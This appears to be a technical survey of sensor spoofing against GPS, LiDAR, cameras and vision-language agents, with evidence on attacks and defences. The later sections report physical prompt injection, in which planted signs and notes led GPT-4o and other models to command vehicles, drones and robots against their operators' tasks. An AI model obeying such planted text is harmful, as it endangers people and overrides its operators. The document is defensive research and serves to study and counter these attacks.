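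OSNMA authenticates the data in the message, including the satellite's orbit and clock corrections, but not the signal's arrival time, which is t₂ in the formula d = c(t₂ − t₁). If someone rebroadcasts a genuine signal, its tags are still valid, but the longer path makes the calculated distance too great. OSNMA also does not protect against jamming or sign GPS signals, so a receiver that uses both systems needs a rule for how far to trust the unsigned GPS data.

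ICAO expects its aviation standards for OSNMA to apply from 2029 and a future generation of receivers to support it. The built-in receivers in today's airliners cannot read Galileo signals, so the incidents over the Baltic are no evidence of how well OSNMA would have worked there. The augmentation systems that broadcast corrections to satellite positions send unencrypted signals that can be falsified. ICAO began work on authentication for them in 2017 and expects to finish validating the standards in November 2027.

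The GPS proposal, Chimera, would authenticate the data, as OSNMA does, and also the signal used for measuring distance. A receiver measures arrival times by comparing the incoming signal with a long public pattern, the spreading code. Chimera would replace small parts of this pattern with secret markers and release the key afterwards. The receiver would keep a short recording of the signal and, once it had the key, check that the markers were in the right places. A rebroadcast would still contain the right markers, so the receiver would also need a good clock to notice the delay.

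Chimera is designed for a newer civil signal, L1C, so receivers that use only the older L1 C/A signal would not benefit. The US military launched an experimental satellite, NTS-3, in August 2025 and planned to test Chimera on it. Ordinary GPS users cannot rely on Chimera yet.

### Power, clock and direction

A receiver can also examine a signal's physical properties. These checks need no cooperation from the satellite operators, and some work on L1 C/A.

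The simplest defence is to measure signal power. Genuine signals are always faint, so a sudden increase is suspicious. The Baltic measurements suggest that this would catch a good deal of interference. The weakest interference the six states recorded was about ten times as strong as the strongest genuine signal, and the strongest interference was about 100,000 times as strong. But those figures include jamming, which needs more power than spoofing. CANSO warns that spoofing signals can cause problems at power levels well below the interference that receivers must withstand, because they resemble genuine signals. A normal power reading is therefore weak evidence that a signal is genuine.

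A clock check uses the fourth unknown in the position calculation, the error of the receiver's own clock. If b is that error and r is the rate at which the clock normally drifts, then after a time Δt the receiver expects

b(t + Δt) ≈ b(t) + rΔt

A jump away from this value suggests that the signals have changed. The check complements OSNMA because a rebroadcast adds delay, which can show up as a clock error even when every tag is valid. The smallest jump it can detect depends on the clock. Inexpensive clocks in phones and cars drift, which hides small changes. Aircraft could do better with a second, independent source of time, and ICAO expects work that includes such sources to be complete by 2030.

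Direction is harder to imitate. Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a spoofer, as Humphreys explains, imitates all of them at once from a single antenna. A receiver with two antenna elements a distance L apart can measure the angle θ between the line joining them and the incoming signal, because the wave reaches one element slightly before the other. The phase difference is

Δφ = 2πL cos θ / λ

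where λ is the wavelength, about 19 cm for the main civil signals. If every "satellite" produces the same phase difference, they are all in the same direction and something is wrong. More elements give better directions and allow the receiver to suppress whatever comes from the suspicious one. This also works against a rebroadcast from one place, which message signing misses. Reflections from buildings make the measurement less reliable in cities, and size is a problem as well. Designers usually place the elements about half a wavelength apart, and 9.5 cm is wider than most phones.

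Many aircraft receivers already have a different safeguard, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Four satellites are enough for a position, so any extra ones allow a test of whether the distances agree. The receiver calculates its best position, works out what each distance should be from there, and adds up the squared differences:

S = Σ(measured distance − expected distance)²

A large S means at least one distance is wrong. RAIM catches faulty satellites and some spoofing, but Aviation Week cites a warning from the flight-software company APG that sophisticated attacks can evade it. A consistent set of false signals passes the test, which only checks whether the signals agree with one another.

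Few people benefit from these defences yet. Current avionics do not detect spoofing automatically or give the crew a specific alert, according to CANSO. Some newer ships and aircraft are adopting spoofing-resistant antennas, but Scientific American describes fitting them across existing fleets as slow and expensive. A crew could carry a tablet with a better satellite chip than the ship's own, but Humphreys warns that after a collision the insurer would probably refuse to pay if the crew had relied on unapproved equipment.

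### Several constellations

A receiver that uses GPS, Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou can compare their signals. If someone imitates only GPS, the GPS position will differ from the other three. The receiver can also keep navigating when one system fails, as long as its software rejects the false signals instead of averaging them with the good ones. A receiver that uses several frequencies can make a similar comparison within each system.

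A strong jammer can block several constellations at once because they use neighbouring frequencies. In the Baltic measurements, interference was centred on the main civil bands of all four systems, and the states also found some in additional Galileo and GPS bands. IATA advises weighing the higher cost of multi-constellation receivers against how well they cope with such broadband interference. A second constellation should help much more against a cheap device that imitates only GPS.

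ICAO has adopted provisions for aircraft receivers that use two frequencies and several satellite constellations, but expects the first operational use between 2032 and 2035.

### What phones, drones and cars have

An ordinary smartphone has a more modern satellite receiver than most airliners. Humphreys told Scientific American that a phone's chip can use four constellations and two or three frequencies. Israel's extensive GPS spoofing in 2024, intended to defend against missiles, still severely disrupted dating apps and delivery services. A phone that reads several constellations can detect a conflict between them, but an app normally receives only a finished position, with no indication of whether the chip found a conflict. Support for OSNMA also depends on the chip and its software, so a phone that uses Galileo does not necessarily check Galileo's authentication tags.

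Most military spoofing targets drones, and armies' continued use of it suggests that it often works. Ramsey Faragher, who directs the Royal Institute of Navigation, called interference an "easy, straightforward shield" against them. Civil drones often depend on GPS too, and a small airframe has little room for a multi-element antenna. Researchers are developing promising alternatives. Zak Kassas's laboratory at Ohio State University has navigated a drone to within a metre using only the signals of mobile phone masts. It has also driven a ground vehicle for nearly five kilometres in the Mojave Desert with an error of a couple of metres while the US military was jamming GPS. The desert test involved jamming, and spoofing adds the problem of recognising that the satellite position is wrong.

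SAE raised the lack of signal authentication in cars in 2023, before Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, had formally started. European rules already require the newest tachographs to support OSNMA, so the technology is available for road vehicles. But tachographs record truck drivers' hours and do not steer the vehicle. Maps, inertial sensors and wheel sensors protect self-driving cars from spoofing more than the satellite receiver does.

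A buyer can usefully ask a supplier whether the receiver verifies OSNMA tags, which physical checks it runs, and whether it passes a warning to the driving or dispatch software along with the position. Without a warning, the agent will act on a doubtful position as it would on a good one. A buyer can't learn much of this from the words "multi-constellation" or "Galileo-compatible" on a data sheet.

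## LiDAR and other range sensors

A false range reading can make a vehicle brake, or fail to brake, within seconds. Much of the research on this danger concerns LiDAR. A basic LiDAR sensor cannot distinguish its own reflected light from light emitted by another source.

### False objects and hidden objects

Researchers have made a vehicle's software report a car or a wall on an empty road, and have also hidden real objects from it, including a person standing in the road. False objects can cause unnecessary braking and hidden ones can cause collisions, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*.

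Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, say that hiding a real object is often more dangerous than creating a phantom one. When a vehicle stops for a phantom, its safety software is working as designed, and people get hurt only if stopping is itself dangerous, for example because another car is close behind. When the software misses a pedestrian, nothing prompts the vehicle to slow down.

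### Laser experiments

The first experiment that added false points to a LiDAR scan dates from 2015, according to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Most later work used a single older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato's team tested nine commercial models, old and new, with three types of object-detection software. They placed more than 6,000 false points in a scan, compared with about 10 in a 2017 experiment. Earlier studies had assumed that attackers could generally form a shape of their choosing, but the team could do this only on the VLP-16. The best existing method of hiding objects also failed on newer sensors, but the team found another that worked on some of them.

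Those tests covered distances of up to 10 metres. Some of the same researchers then moved to a private road. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a study presented in 2025, aimed a roadside laser at a car that approached at up to 60 km/h from as far as 110 metres away. They tried to hide a pedestrian from one of the newer sensors, which ran its manufacturer's own detection software. At 60 km/h they got these results:

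| Distance from car to pedestrian | Missed under attack | Missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% |

A car needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. The software therefore missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until it was too late to stop. The detector also missed pedestrians without the attack, as the last column shows. At 60–70 metres it did so about a quarter of the time, so the attack explains only part of the 100% in that row. Between 20 and 40 metres, the attack caused nearly all of the misses.

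These runs measured what the detection software missed, but they don't show how an automated car would have behaved. Sato and colleagues explain on their project page that the pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety, and that a licensed driver drove the experimental vehicle.

An attacker hiding a pedestrian also has to keep them hidden over many scans, whereas a phantom object may cause hard braking by appearing in only a few. A car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to travel 50 metres, during which a sensor that scans ten times a second makes about 30 scans. If the software detects the pedestrian in a few of them, the car may still brake. Software that combines several scans is harder to predict because errors can stay in its memory. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of more than 460,000 LiDAR scans for testing simulated attacks, lets developers measure how such errors build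 up.

The 2025 team also tested a small automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV, but under attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In another test, the team added a phantom wall while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. Both tests used an older sensor.

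Sato and colleagues kept the speeds low to protect the facilities and because the test road was short. They think a hard crash at higher speed is very likely feasible, but this combines two separate results. Software missed a pedestrian at 60 km/h, and a different vehicle with a different sensor crashed at 5 km/h. They call their system "costly" and acknowledge that robotaxi companies such as Waymo may have their own defences. They informed several companies before publishing.

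### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting

Two features of newer LiDAR sensors make laser attacks harder. Engineers designed both features to stop sensors from interfering with one another, for instance when several automated cars meet at a junction.

Timing randomisation delays each pulse by a random amount ε. The real echo arrives later by the same amount, so the measured distance stays correct. A false pulse from outside doesn't follow the delay, so its calculated distance changes by cε/2, where c is the speed of light, or 15 centimetres for every nanosecond of delay. False points that should have formed the back of a car end up scattered at different distances.

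This works well against carefully timed false objects, which Sato's team could produce on the road only with older sensors. It is much less effective against attacks that hide real objects, because an attacker can mask the real echoes without arranging the false points into a shape.

Pulse fingerprinting lets a sensor recognise its own light. For each measurement, the sensor sends two pulses separated by an interval Δt that it has just chosen. It accepts a returning pair only if the measured interval Δt′ is close enough to the original:

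|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ

Here τ is a small tolerance for measurement error. In laboratory tests on two sensors with fingerprinting, the hiding method that had worked on other new sensors removed at most about 20% of the points. On a third model, the fingerprint was too simple to help. Later attacks have weakened fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues still consider newer sensors essential and urge manufacturers to make the randomisation and fingerprints as strong as they can. Eye safety limits how complex a fingerprint can be, because a more complex one needs more laser power. Using power for authentication also shortens the sensor's range.

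*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno et al., 2026) describes a chip that randomly varies both the interval between two pulses and their relative strength. The second random feature requires no extra pulses. If the pulses leave with strengths A₁ and A₂, and a fraction k of each comes back, the ratio is still kA₁/kA₂ = A₁/A₂, so the sensor can check it whatever the distance or colour of the target. A false pair has to match both the interval and the ratio.

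With this check, 73% of measurements survived an attack, compared with none without it, and a pedestrian 40 metres away reappeared in the scan. But the team tested only one kind of attack, indoors, and applied the check afterwards to recorded data, so they still have to show that the chip can do it live. Frequency-modulated LiDAR measures distance with continuous light and naturally rejects most light that isn't its own. Nonaka and colleagues say its cost and complexity have kept it out of most cars.

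### Detecting and repairing a noisy scan

When a laser hides a pedestrian by burying the real echoes, it comes close to jamming. The affected part of the scan fills with points at random distances, which looks nothing like an empty road. Sato and colleagues think that this pattern should not be hard to detect and suggest a test based on entropy, a measure of disorder:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of the measured distances is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of points in distance band i. A flat wall straight ahead puts nearly all the points in one band, so H is close to zero. Random points spread over all the bands and make H large. Leaves and heavy rain also scatter points, so a usable test would have to allow for ordinary scatter.

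*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that instead looks for the attack's signature in the sensor's raw timing data, before the sensor turns it into points. Either kind of detector would alert the vehicle that its view is partly blocked, and it could then slow down, but neither would restore the missing pedestrian to the sensor's data.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network, PULSAR-Net, that recovers objects hidden by jamming. For each direction, a LiDAR sensor records how the strength of the incoming light changes over time, picks a peak and discards the rest. During an attack it usually picks a false pulse, but the weaker genuine echo is often still in the recording. Many modern sensors measure in several directions at once. Light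 from an outside laser spreads over all the receivers and produces the same pattern in each, whereas real echoes differ because the objects are at different distances. PULSAR-Net compares the recordings, marks the false pulses and removes them, and the sensor then picks its peak from what is left.

The researchers, some of whom work at Sony, tested the network on a production-ready sensor with 700 real scans made under attack. It recovered 92% of hidden vehicles with the sensor stationary and 73% with the sensor moving at up to about 30 km/h. In the stationary tests, the best object detector scored 67.1 (out of 100) without an attack, zero under attack and 69.4 after the repair. The driving tests had no comparison without an attack, so some of the 27% of vehicles that stayed hidden might have been hard to detect anyway.

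PULSAR-Net is the strongest published defence against laser hiding, and the researchers trained it entirely on simulated attacks. However, most sensors on the road could not use it without modification, because they discard the recordings it needs. It also ran on a powerful graphics card.

### Mirrors

Randomisation and fingerprinting check whether light came from the sensor. With a mirror, it did. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested mirrors that cost about $60 and needed no electronics. A pulse that hits a mirror can bounce onto some other object and come back the same way. The sensor's calculation assumes a straight path, so the object appears behind the mirror, at

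d = (distance from sensor to mirror) + (distance from mirror to object)

In the terms used for Weckert's phones, the source is genuine and the reading is false.

The team used a Kia Soul with one roof-mounted LiDAR sensor, controlled by Autoware. At 8 km/h, the car stopped for a phantom in every run they counted as successful. This leaves out any unsuccessful runs, so it is not a success rate. The detection software labelled the clearest phantom a vehicle with 74% confidence. It labelled weaker ones "unknown", but the planning software treated those as obstacles too.

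In a separate test, a mirror hid a traffic cone, and Autoware's map marked the spot as free. The car was parked throughout, so the test doesn't show what it would have done as it approached. A moving car's cameras might also have detected the mirror, which stood between the car and the cone.

In simulation, the car braked sharply for a phantom obstacle and the car behind rear-ended it. This shows why a false stop can be dangerous, but it's weak evidence about how often such a crash would happen. Yahia and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated phantom was a simplified cluster of points, that the car behind followed basic rules, and that the physical tests covered one family of sensors, in clear, dry weather and at low speed. A vehicle that compares LiDAR with its cameras might also reject the phantom, though they warn that the two often disagree even without an attack, for example in darkness.

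In another test, a thermal camera showed that the spot where the phantom appeared was the same temperature as the ground around it, and the mirror used to hide the cone showed up as a cool rectangle on the warm road. Hot weather, rain or a dirty lens could obscure either clue, and the camera is an extra part to buy and maintain.

Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, offer a software defence that needs only the LiDAR data and the vehicle's own position estimate. It looks for large flat surfaces that might be mirrors and tests whatever appears behind them in three ways:

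1. The straight line from the sensor to a phantom point must pass through the mirror's surface.
2. A mirror is opaque, so any point that appears behind it along that line must be a reflection.
3. Light reflects off the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light each time, only ρ² remains, so the phantom is darker than a real object would be.

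The software monitors a suspicious object over several scans before deleting its points. It delays only the data from the direction of the suspected mirror, by a fraction of a second.

On nine recordings from the earlier mirror experiments, the defence removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and left 99.99% of all other points alone. The second figure is at least as important, because hiding a real object is more dangerous than adding a phantom one. In simulated drives without the defence, the car stopped for a phantom every time, and any car following it hit it from behind. With the defence, there were no false stops or crashes in the simulated drives that reproduced the original attack.

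Several of the researchers who produced the evidence so far had also worked on the original attack. The nine recordings all come from one sensor at one site, at about 8 km/h. No one has yet reported a test in which the software protected a moving automated car. The software deals only with added objects, not hidden ones, and Bouferroum and colleagues did not test the effects of weather.

### Rain

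Most of these experiments took place in dry conditions. Capraru and colleagues combined simulations with real measurements and found that rain changes both attacks and defences. They model the strength P of the light that returns from an object at distance z as

P = (ρ/z²) exp(−2αz), with α = 0.01 R^0.6

ρ is the share of light that the object reflects, and R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. For an object 20 metres away, rain of 5 mm per hour leaves about 35% of the clear-weather signal, and 30 mm per hour leaves about 5%. Wet roads weaken the signal further because a film of water reflects light away from the sensor. In one comparison, heavy rain removed more than 90% of the ground points beyond 12 metres.

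Such a scan contains fewer real points, so an attacker may need fewer false ones. In the simulations, the attack needed fewer false points in rain only at distances of 20 metres or more; at shorter distances it needed as many as in clear weather. Rain also weakens the light that reaches a roadside attacker from the sensor, which reduces the distance from which a timed attack can work.

Capraru and colleagues found a clearer effect on two families of software defence. One uses geometry to check whether an object is real. A solid object should block the laser and leave a "shadow" behind it that contains no points, so software can reject a supposed car that has no shadow. On a wet road, missing ground points leave gaps that look like shadows, so a phantom car can seem to have one.

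The other family of defences checks whether objects move and change smoothly from scan to scan. Rain makes even real objects look inconsistent. The number of points on a car 13 metres away varied between about 50 and 100 as the rainfall changed. A strict check therefore raises false alarms about real cars, and loosening it lets phantoms through. Dry-weather figures probably overstate how well these defences work, so evaluations should include results from wet roads.

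### Positioning, radar and ultrasonic sensors

Some vehicles also use LiDAR to locate themselves by matching each scan with a map or with earlier scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) shows that false points can make the resulting position estimate wrong even in places with plenty of landmarks, where earlier attacks had been less effective. It also proposes a defence that switches to the inertial sensors when the LiDAR estimate disagrees with their readings. This needs no extra hardware, but inertial errors grow with time, so the defence can cover only a limited interruption.

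Mirrors can cause positioning errors too. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), the effect weakened when the mirror wasn't close to the vehicle's path, and wind made an outdoor installation unreliable. *MirrorDrift* suggests adding more LiDAR sensors, wheel sensors or satellite positioning as a check. Satellite positioning has the weaknesses described above, so it's more useful as one of several checks than as the only one.

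Researchers have also found vulnerabilities in radar and in ultrasonic sensors, which time echoes of sound over short distances, but defenders can learn less about today's automated cars from this work than from the LiDAR studies. Sato and colleagues suggest using both types alongside LiDAR, but warn that more sensors cost more and may give attackers new ways in. Buyers can ask how each of the three types of sensor recognises its own signal.

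### What a low-sophistication attacker can do

Laser attacks on moving vehicles are still beyond this attacker, for the reasons given in the rating of the roadside system. Capraru and colleagues also say that laser attacks require substantial resources, although they think one recent design has brought them from the laboratory to the "garage". Even that design requires considerable expertise.

Mirrors are within reach. A week of preparation scores 1 point, a proficient person 3 and less than a day beside a road 1, with nothing for public knowledge or standard equipment. That makes 5 points at most, which is high feasibility. (These scores are estimates, like the earlier ones.)

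The attacker's chance of success is much less certain. Yahia's team chose the car's route and speed and could watch the sensor's output, which a stranger could not do. Their car also relied on a single LiDAR sensor, and nobody has published a comparable test on a commercial robotaxi. If the attack worked, the most likely result would be an unnecessary stop, which the attacker could also cause by standing in the road. A mirror could keep stopping cars after the attacker left, but an operator would probably notice several vehicles stopping at the same spot.

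Using a mirror to hide a real obstacle would be much more serious. The only direct evidence comes from tests involving a parked car and a traffic cone, and MirrorGuard does not cover this case. The materials are cheap enough that a company running automated vehicles should test the attack on a closed track with its own sensors and software.

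## Road signs, printed text and other planted images

A printed sheet costs less than a mirror and needs no aiming. Cameras are also more vulnerable to planted images than range sensors, because a sign's meaning comes from its appearance. LiDAR can usually detect a flat plate beside the road, but not what is printed on it.

Some planted images make software misread a sign, while others contain plain words that the software reads correctly but follows when it shouldn't. Researchers have tested altered signs on cars sold to the public, but the evidence on planted words comes from laboratories and simulations.

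### Altered signs on ordinary cars

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network that picks out traffic signs in its images. The car shows the signs on the dashboard, and some cars also react to them. Since 2017, researchers have shown that printed patterns can make such networks miss a real sign or report one that isn't there. But they worked mostly with academic neural networks, whose details are public, and the two earlier papers that tested commercial cars each covered only one car model.

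Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from popular brands for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They applied three published methods of hiding a sign with stickers to two public neural networks, then tried the resulting stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised both signs and the other three recognised one each, which gave five pairings of car and sign, and 30 combinations of pairing, method and network. The team drove each combination three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun.

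The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, they hid the sign in all three runs. That is an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes stopped the same car from recognising stop signs, but it still recognised speed-limit signs under every sticker. The published success rates were a poor guide to which stickers would work. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the two methods that succeeded had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%.

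Part of the gap between 6.67% and 51.6% arises because earlier papers generally scored single video frames on academic models, while Wang and colleagues scored whole drives past a sign. Each combination was also run only three times. A sticker that worked half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight, although 84 failures in 84 runs make it unlikely that many of the 28 combinations worked that often. The team also had to rebuild the three methods because their inventors had not released the code. In a check on academic models, two of the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals and the third did better.

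Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because the figure counts all the sales of five brands and the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands. They list five models so that readers can't identify the four they tested. The test also recorded what appeared on the dashboard of a human-driven car, not whether the car would have stopped, and it included no robotaxi.

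### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues think the low success rate may be partly due to how cars store signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking would typically have dropped it within about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed its position.

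To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed every time the camera gets a proper look at it. A fake sign needs to succeed only once. If p is the chance that the attack works at a single look, and the looks are independent of one another, then over m looks:

- chance that a real sign stays hidden = pᵐ
- chance that the car accepts a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Suppose the car's software checks for a sign ten times per drive, and the results are independent. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign at each check hides it from all ten in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of drives. If the software has a 10% chance of accepting a fake sign at each check, it accepts the sign at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of drives.

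Real looks are not independent, since the sticker, the light and the camera are the same each time. In the extreme case where all ten looks agree, the results go back to 90% and 10%. The true figures probably lie in between, so the memory makes hiding harder and faking easier, but by less than it would if the looks were independent.

A faster car also has less time to detect the sign. The test runs began about 50 metres from it, a distance that takes 22 seconds at 5 mph and less than four at 30 mph. If the car looks once per second and the sticker again hides the sign in 90% of looks, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach in about 10% of drives at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. The car-park test may therefore make the cars with a memory seem safer than they would be on a road.

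Wang and colleagues use a fuller version of these formulas that lets the success rate change with distance. They applied it to printed signs photographed outdoors and run through academic models, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph and an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The three hiding methods had average success rates of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% per frame, which fell to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2% over a whole approach. A version of one method that produces fake signs had a success rate of 87.6% over an approach. The whole-approach figures are all calculated, and the team did not try fake signs on the four cars.

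The memory can't fully explain the 28 failures. The one car without it also recognised its stop sign under every sticker, and the car that the stickers fooled has it. A simpler possibility is that patterns designed for public networks often don't work on the different networks inside commercial cars. Both factors could contribute, and the test can't separate them.

A defence against hiding therefore has to restore the sign at only one look, while a defence against fake signs has to work at every look. A designer could make the car wait for several sightings before storing a sign, but this would make real signs easier to hide. If the car needed three sightings out of ten, the fake sign in the example would get through in 7% of drives instead of 65%, but the hiding sticker would succeed in 93% instead of 35%. Checking the sign against a stored map avoids this trade-off where the map is up to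 date.

Designing a hiding sticker takes expertise that a low-sophistication attacker, by definition, lacks. Even Wang's team consulted the inventors of the three methods before rebuilding them. But such an attacker could use a ready-made sticker for a particular car, just as they could use a finished laser device. A plain copy of a real sign needs no special design, but it would also fool human drivers, who might report it.

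### Words that an agent obeys

*CHAI* tested planted instructions (environmental prompt injection) on drones, a driving system and a small robot car, using two vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B. The researchers used a program to search for effective signs, then tested those signs on scenes the program had not used. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

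| Agent | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving system | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

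InternVL gave the wrong driving answer in a third of the scenes even without a misleading sign, so the sign accounts for only 18 of the 51 percentage points.

The drone scenes came from simulators, and the driving scenes were photographs of real streets with the sign added digitally. Only the robot car tests used printed signs. Another vehicle blocked the car's way, so the right command was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model's command was to proceed. The team scored the models' commands for photographs from the car's camera, so the 93% is a rate of wrong commands, not collisions. In a separate simulation of a whole landing, the drone chose the safer roof in every run without a sign and went to the dangerous one in 92% of runs with one.

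GPT-4o's written explanations show that it had detected the danger. In one robot-car case, the explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then gave the sign as the reason to continue.

To copy the whole *CHAI* method, an attacker would need the skill to run the search. The team also assumed that the attacker knew the instructions the agent's developer had given the model. Simple notes can work too, though less often. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a robot's worktable with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They asked three models which item the robot should pick up and where to put it. Across 20 notes, the answer matched the note in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never had this effect. The robot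 did not move in any of the study's 5,670 trials.

Success depended heavily on the note. One group of five never worked on any model, and another group worked in more than half of the trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. When the operator's command spelled out the whole sorting rule instead of naming one basket, the attack's success rate rose from 19% to 32% with GPT-4o and from 21% to 41% with Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite.

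A handwritten note scores about 1 point in the five-factor rating, for less than a day of access to the place where the agent works. It is the cheapest attack described so far and well within reach of a low-sophistication attacker. (This score is also an estimate.)

Success rates in other studies vary widely. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 70–98% in simulated homes and cities, using a program that also chose where to put the text. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for wearable devices such as smart glasses. The Claude and GPT families were generally less affected than the others, and some large models were among the more vulnerable. Planted text influenced navigation and safety judgements, which robots rely on, more than most other tasks.

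The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as where the agent works, so these figures go out of date quickly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a company that has since changed its model can't assume that the attacks or the defences will work as they did in these tests. None of the tests of planted words used a robot, drone or vehicle in commercial service.

### Filtering or ignoring text

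Researchers disagree about what an agent should do with the words it sees. The simplest answer is to make it disregard them. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the influence of a note:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Having the model check its plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
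| Covering all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are attack success rates. In the separate check, the model used the picture, the operator's command and the proposed plan to assess whether the plan followed the command. The last defence used software to find the text in the picture and paint over it.

These results look excellent, but the task suited the defences because a robot can sort plastic fruit without reading anything. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the same defences could hinder a robot that has to read shelf numbers, food packaging or medicine labels.

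Telling models to ignore text worked much less well in Li and Chen (2026), *Extended to Reality*. They placed objects with writing on them in a virtual office, home and suburb, and asked models to describe what they saw. Without a defence, the planted text misled Gemini 2.0 Flash in 63.1% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 65.1%. An instruction to ignore any commands in the image lowered these rates only to 48.6% and 43.4%. A more specialised instruction lowered them to 43.3% and 40.7%.

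Li and Chen also tried two checks on the object that carried the text. One looked for impossible geometry, such as writing that floats in the air, and attacks still succeeded about 40% of the time. The other tested whether the object looked consistent from several viewpoints, and attacks succeeded about 50% of the time. A real whiteboard on a real wall passes both checks, which helps explain their limited effect. The detector that did worst asked the model to output a code word whenever an image contained instructions. It missed every planted text and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of clean images.

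The difference between the two studies may come from the task. A sorting robot has a precise command, so a note stands out, while a model asked to describe a room should normally take account of the writing in it. The studies also used different models. Li and Chen repeated the attack without defences in a real office, home and neighbourhood, where it succeeded in 52.3% and 55.8% of images. These tests measured the models' descriptions, not what a robot would do with them.

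Two existing safety defences also failed to stop more than half of the planted harmful instructions in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation-only study. The instructions succeeded in 52% of cases under one defence and 65% under the other. Without a defence, they succeeded in 59% of cases with GPT-4o and 75% with Qwen3-VL.

Filtering also removes useful signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* measures this effect with an agent that edits pictures. Some pictures contained misleading instructions, and others contained notices the agent should respect, such as a copyright warning. A filter that removed every embedded instruction reduced the agent's obedience to both kinds of text to 0%.

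### Requiring signed instructions

Another answer is to let the agent read everything but take orders only from people who can prove who they are. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, describe a system of this type for robots that use a language model to plan:

1. The operator approves a mission in a fixed format, which lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, and a time limit. The operator then signs it digitally.
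2. The language model proposes actions. It may use anything it has seen or read.
3. One program checks each action against the signed mission, and a separate one checks whether it is physically safe.
4. The robot acts only if both programs accept the action.

In symbols, the robot may carry out action a in state s at time t only if

a ∈ Π_M(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

Here Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M allows at that moment, and S is the safety test. The safety test is not enough by itself, because a robot can carry a parcel to the wrong room without bumping into anything.

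The system also labels each piece of information with its origin. The robot's trusted sensors may update its position or report an obstacle. Text that the camera picks up counts as an observation, but it can't change the destination, the object to deliver or the permission to record video. This is more precise than trusting or distrusting all of the model's input.

Chepuri and Srivastava made 240 attempts to change a mission, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B as planners. The planners accepted the change in 109 attempts, and the authorisation check rejected all 109 resulting actions. A program that compares a proposed destination with the signed one should always notice a difference, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. In practice, errors are more likely to come from elsewhere, such as an operator signing a mission that allows too much or a robot mistaking one room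 for another. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and have not yet connected the system to a robot or a simulator.

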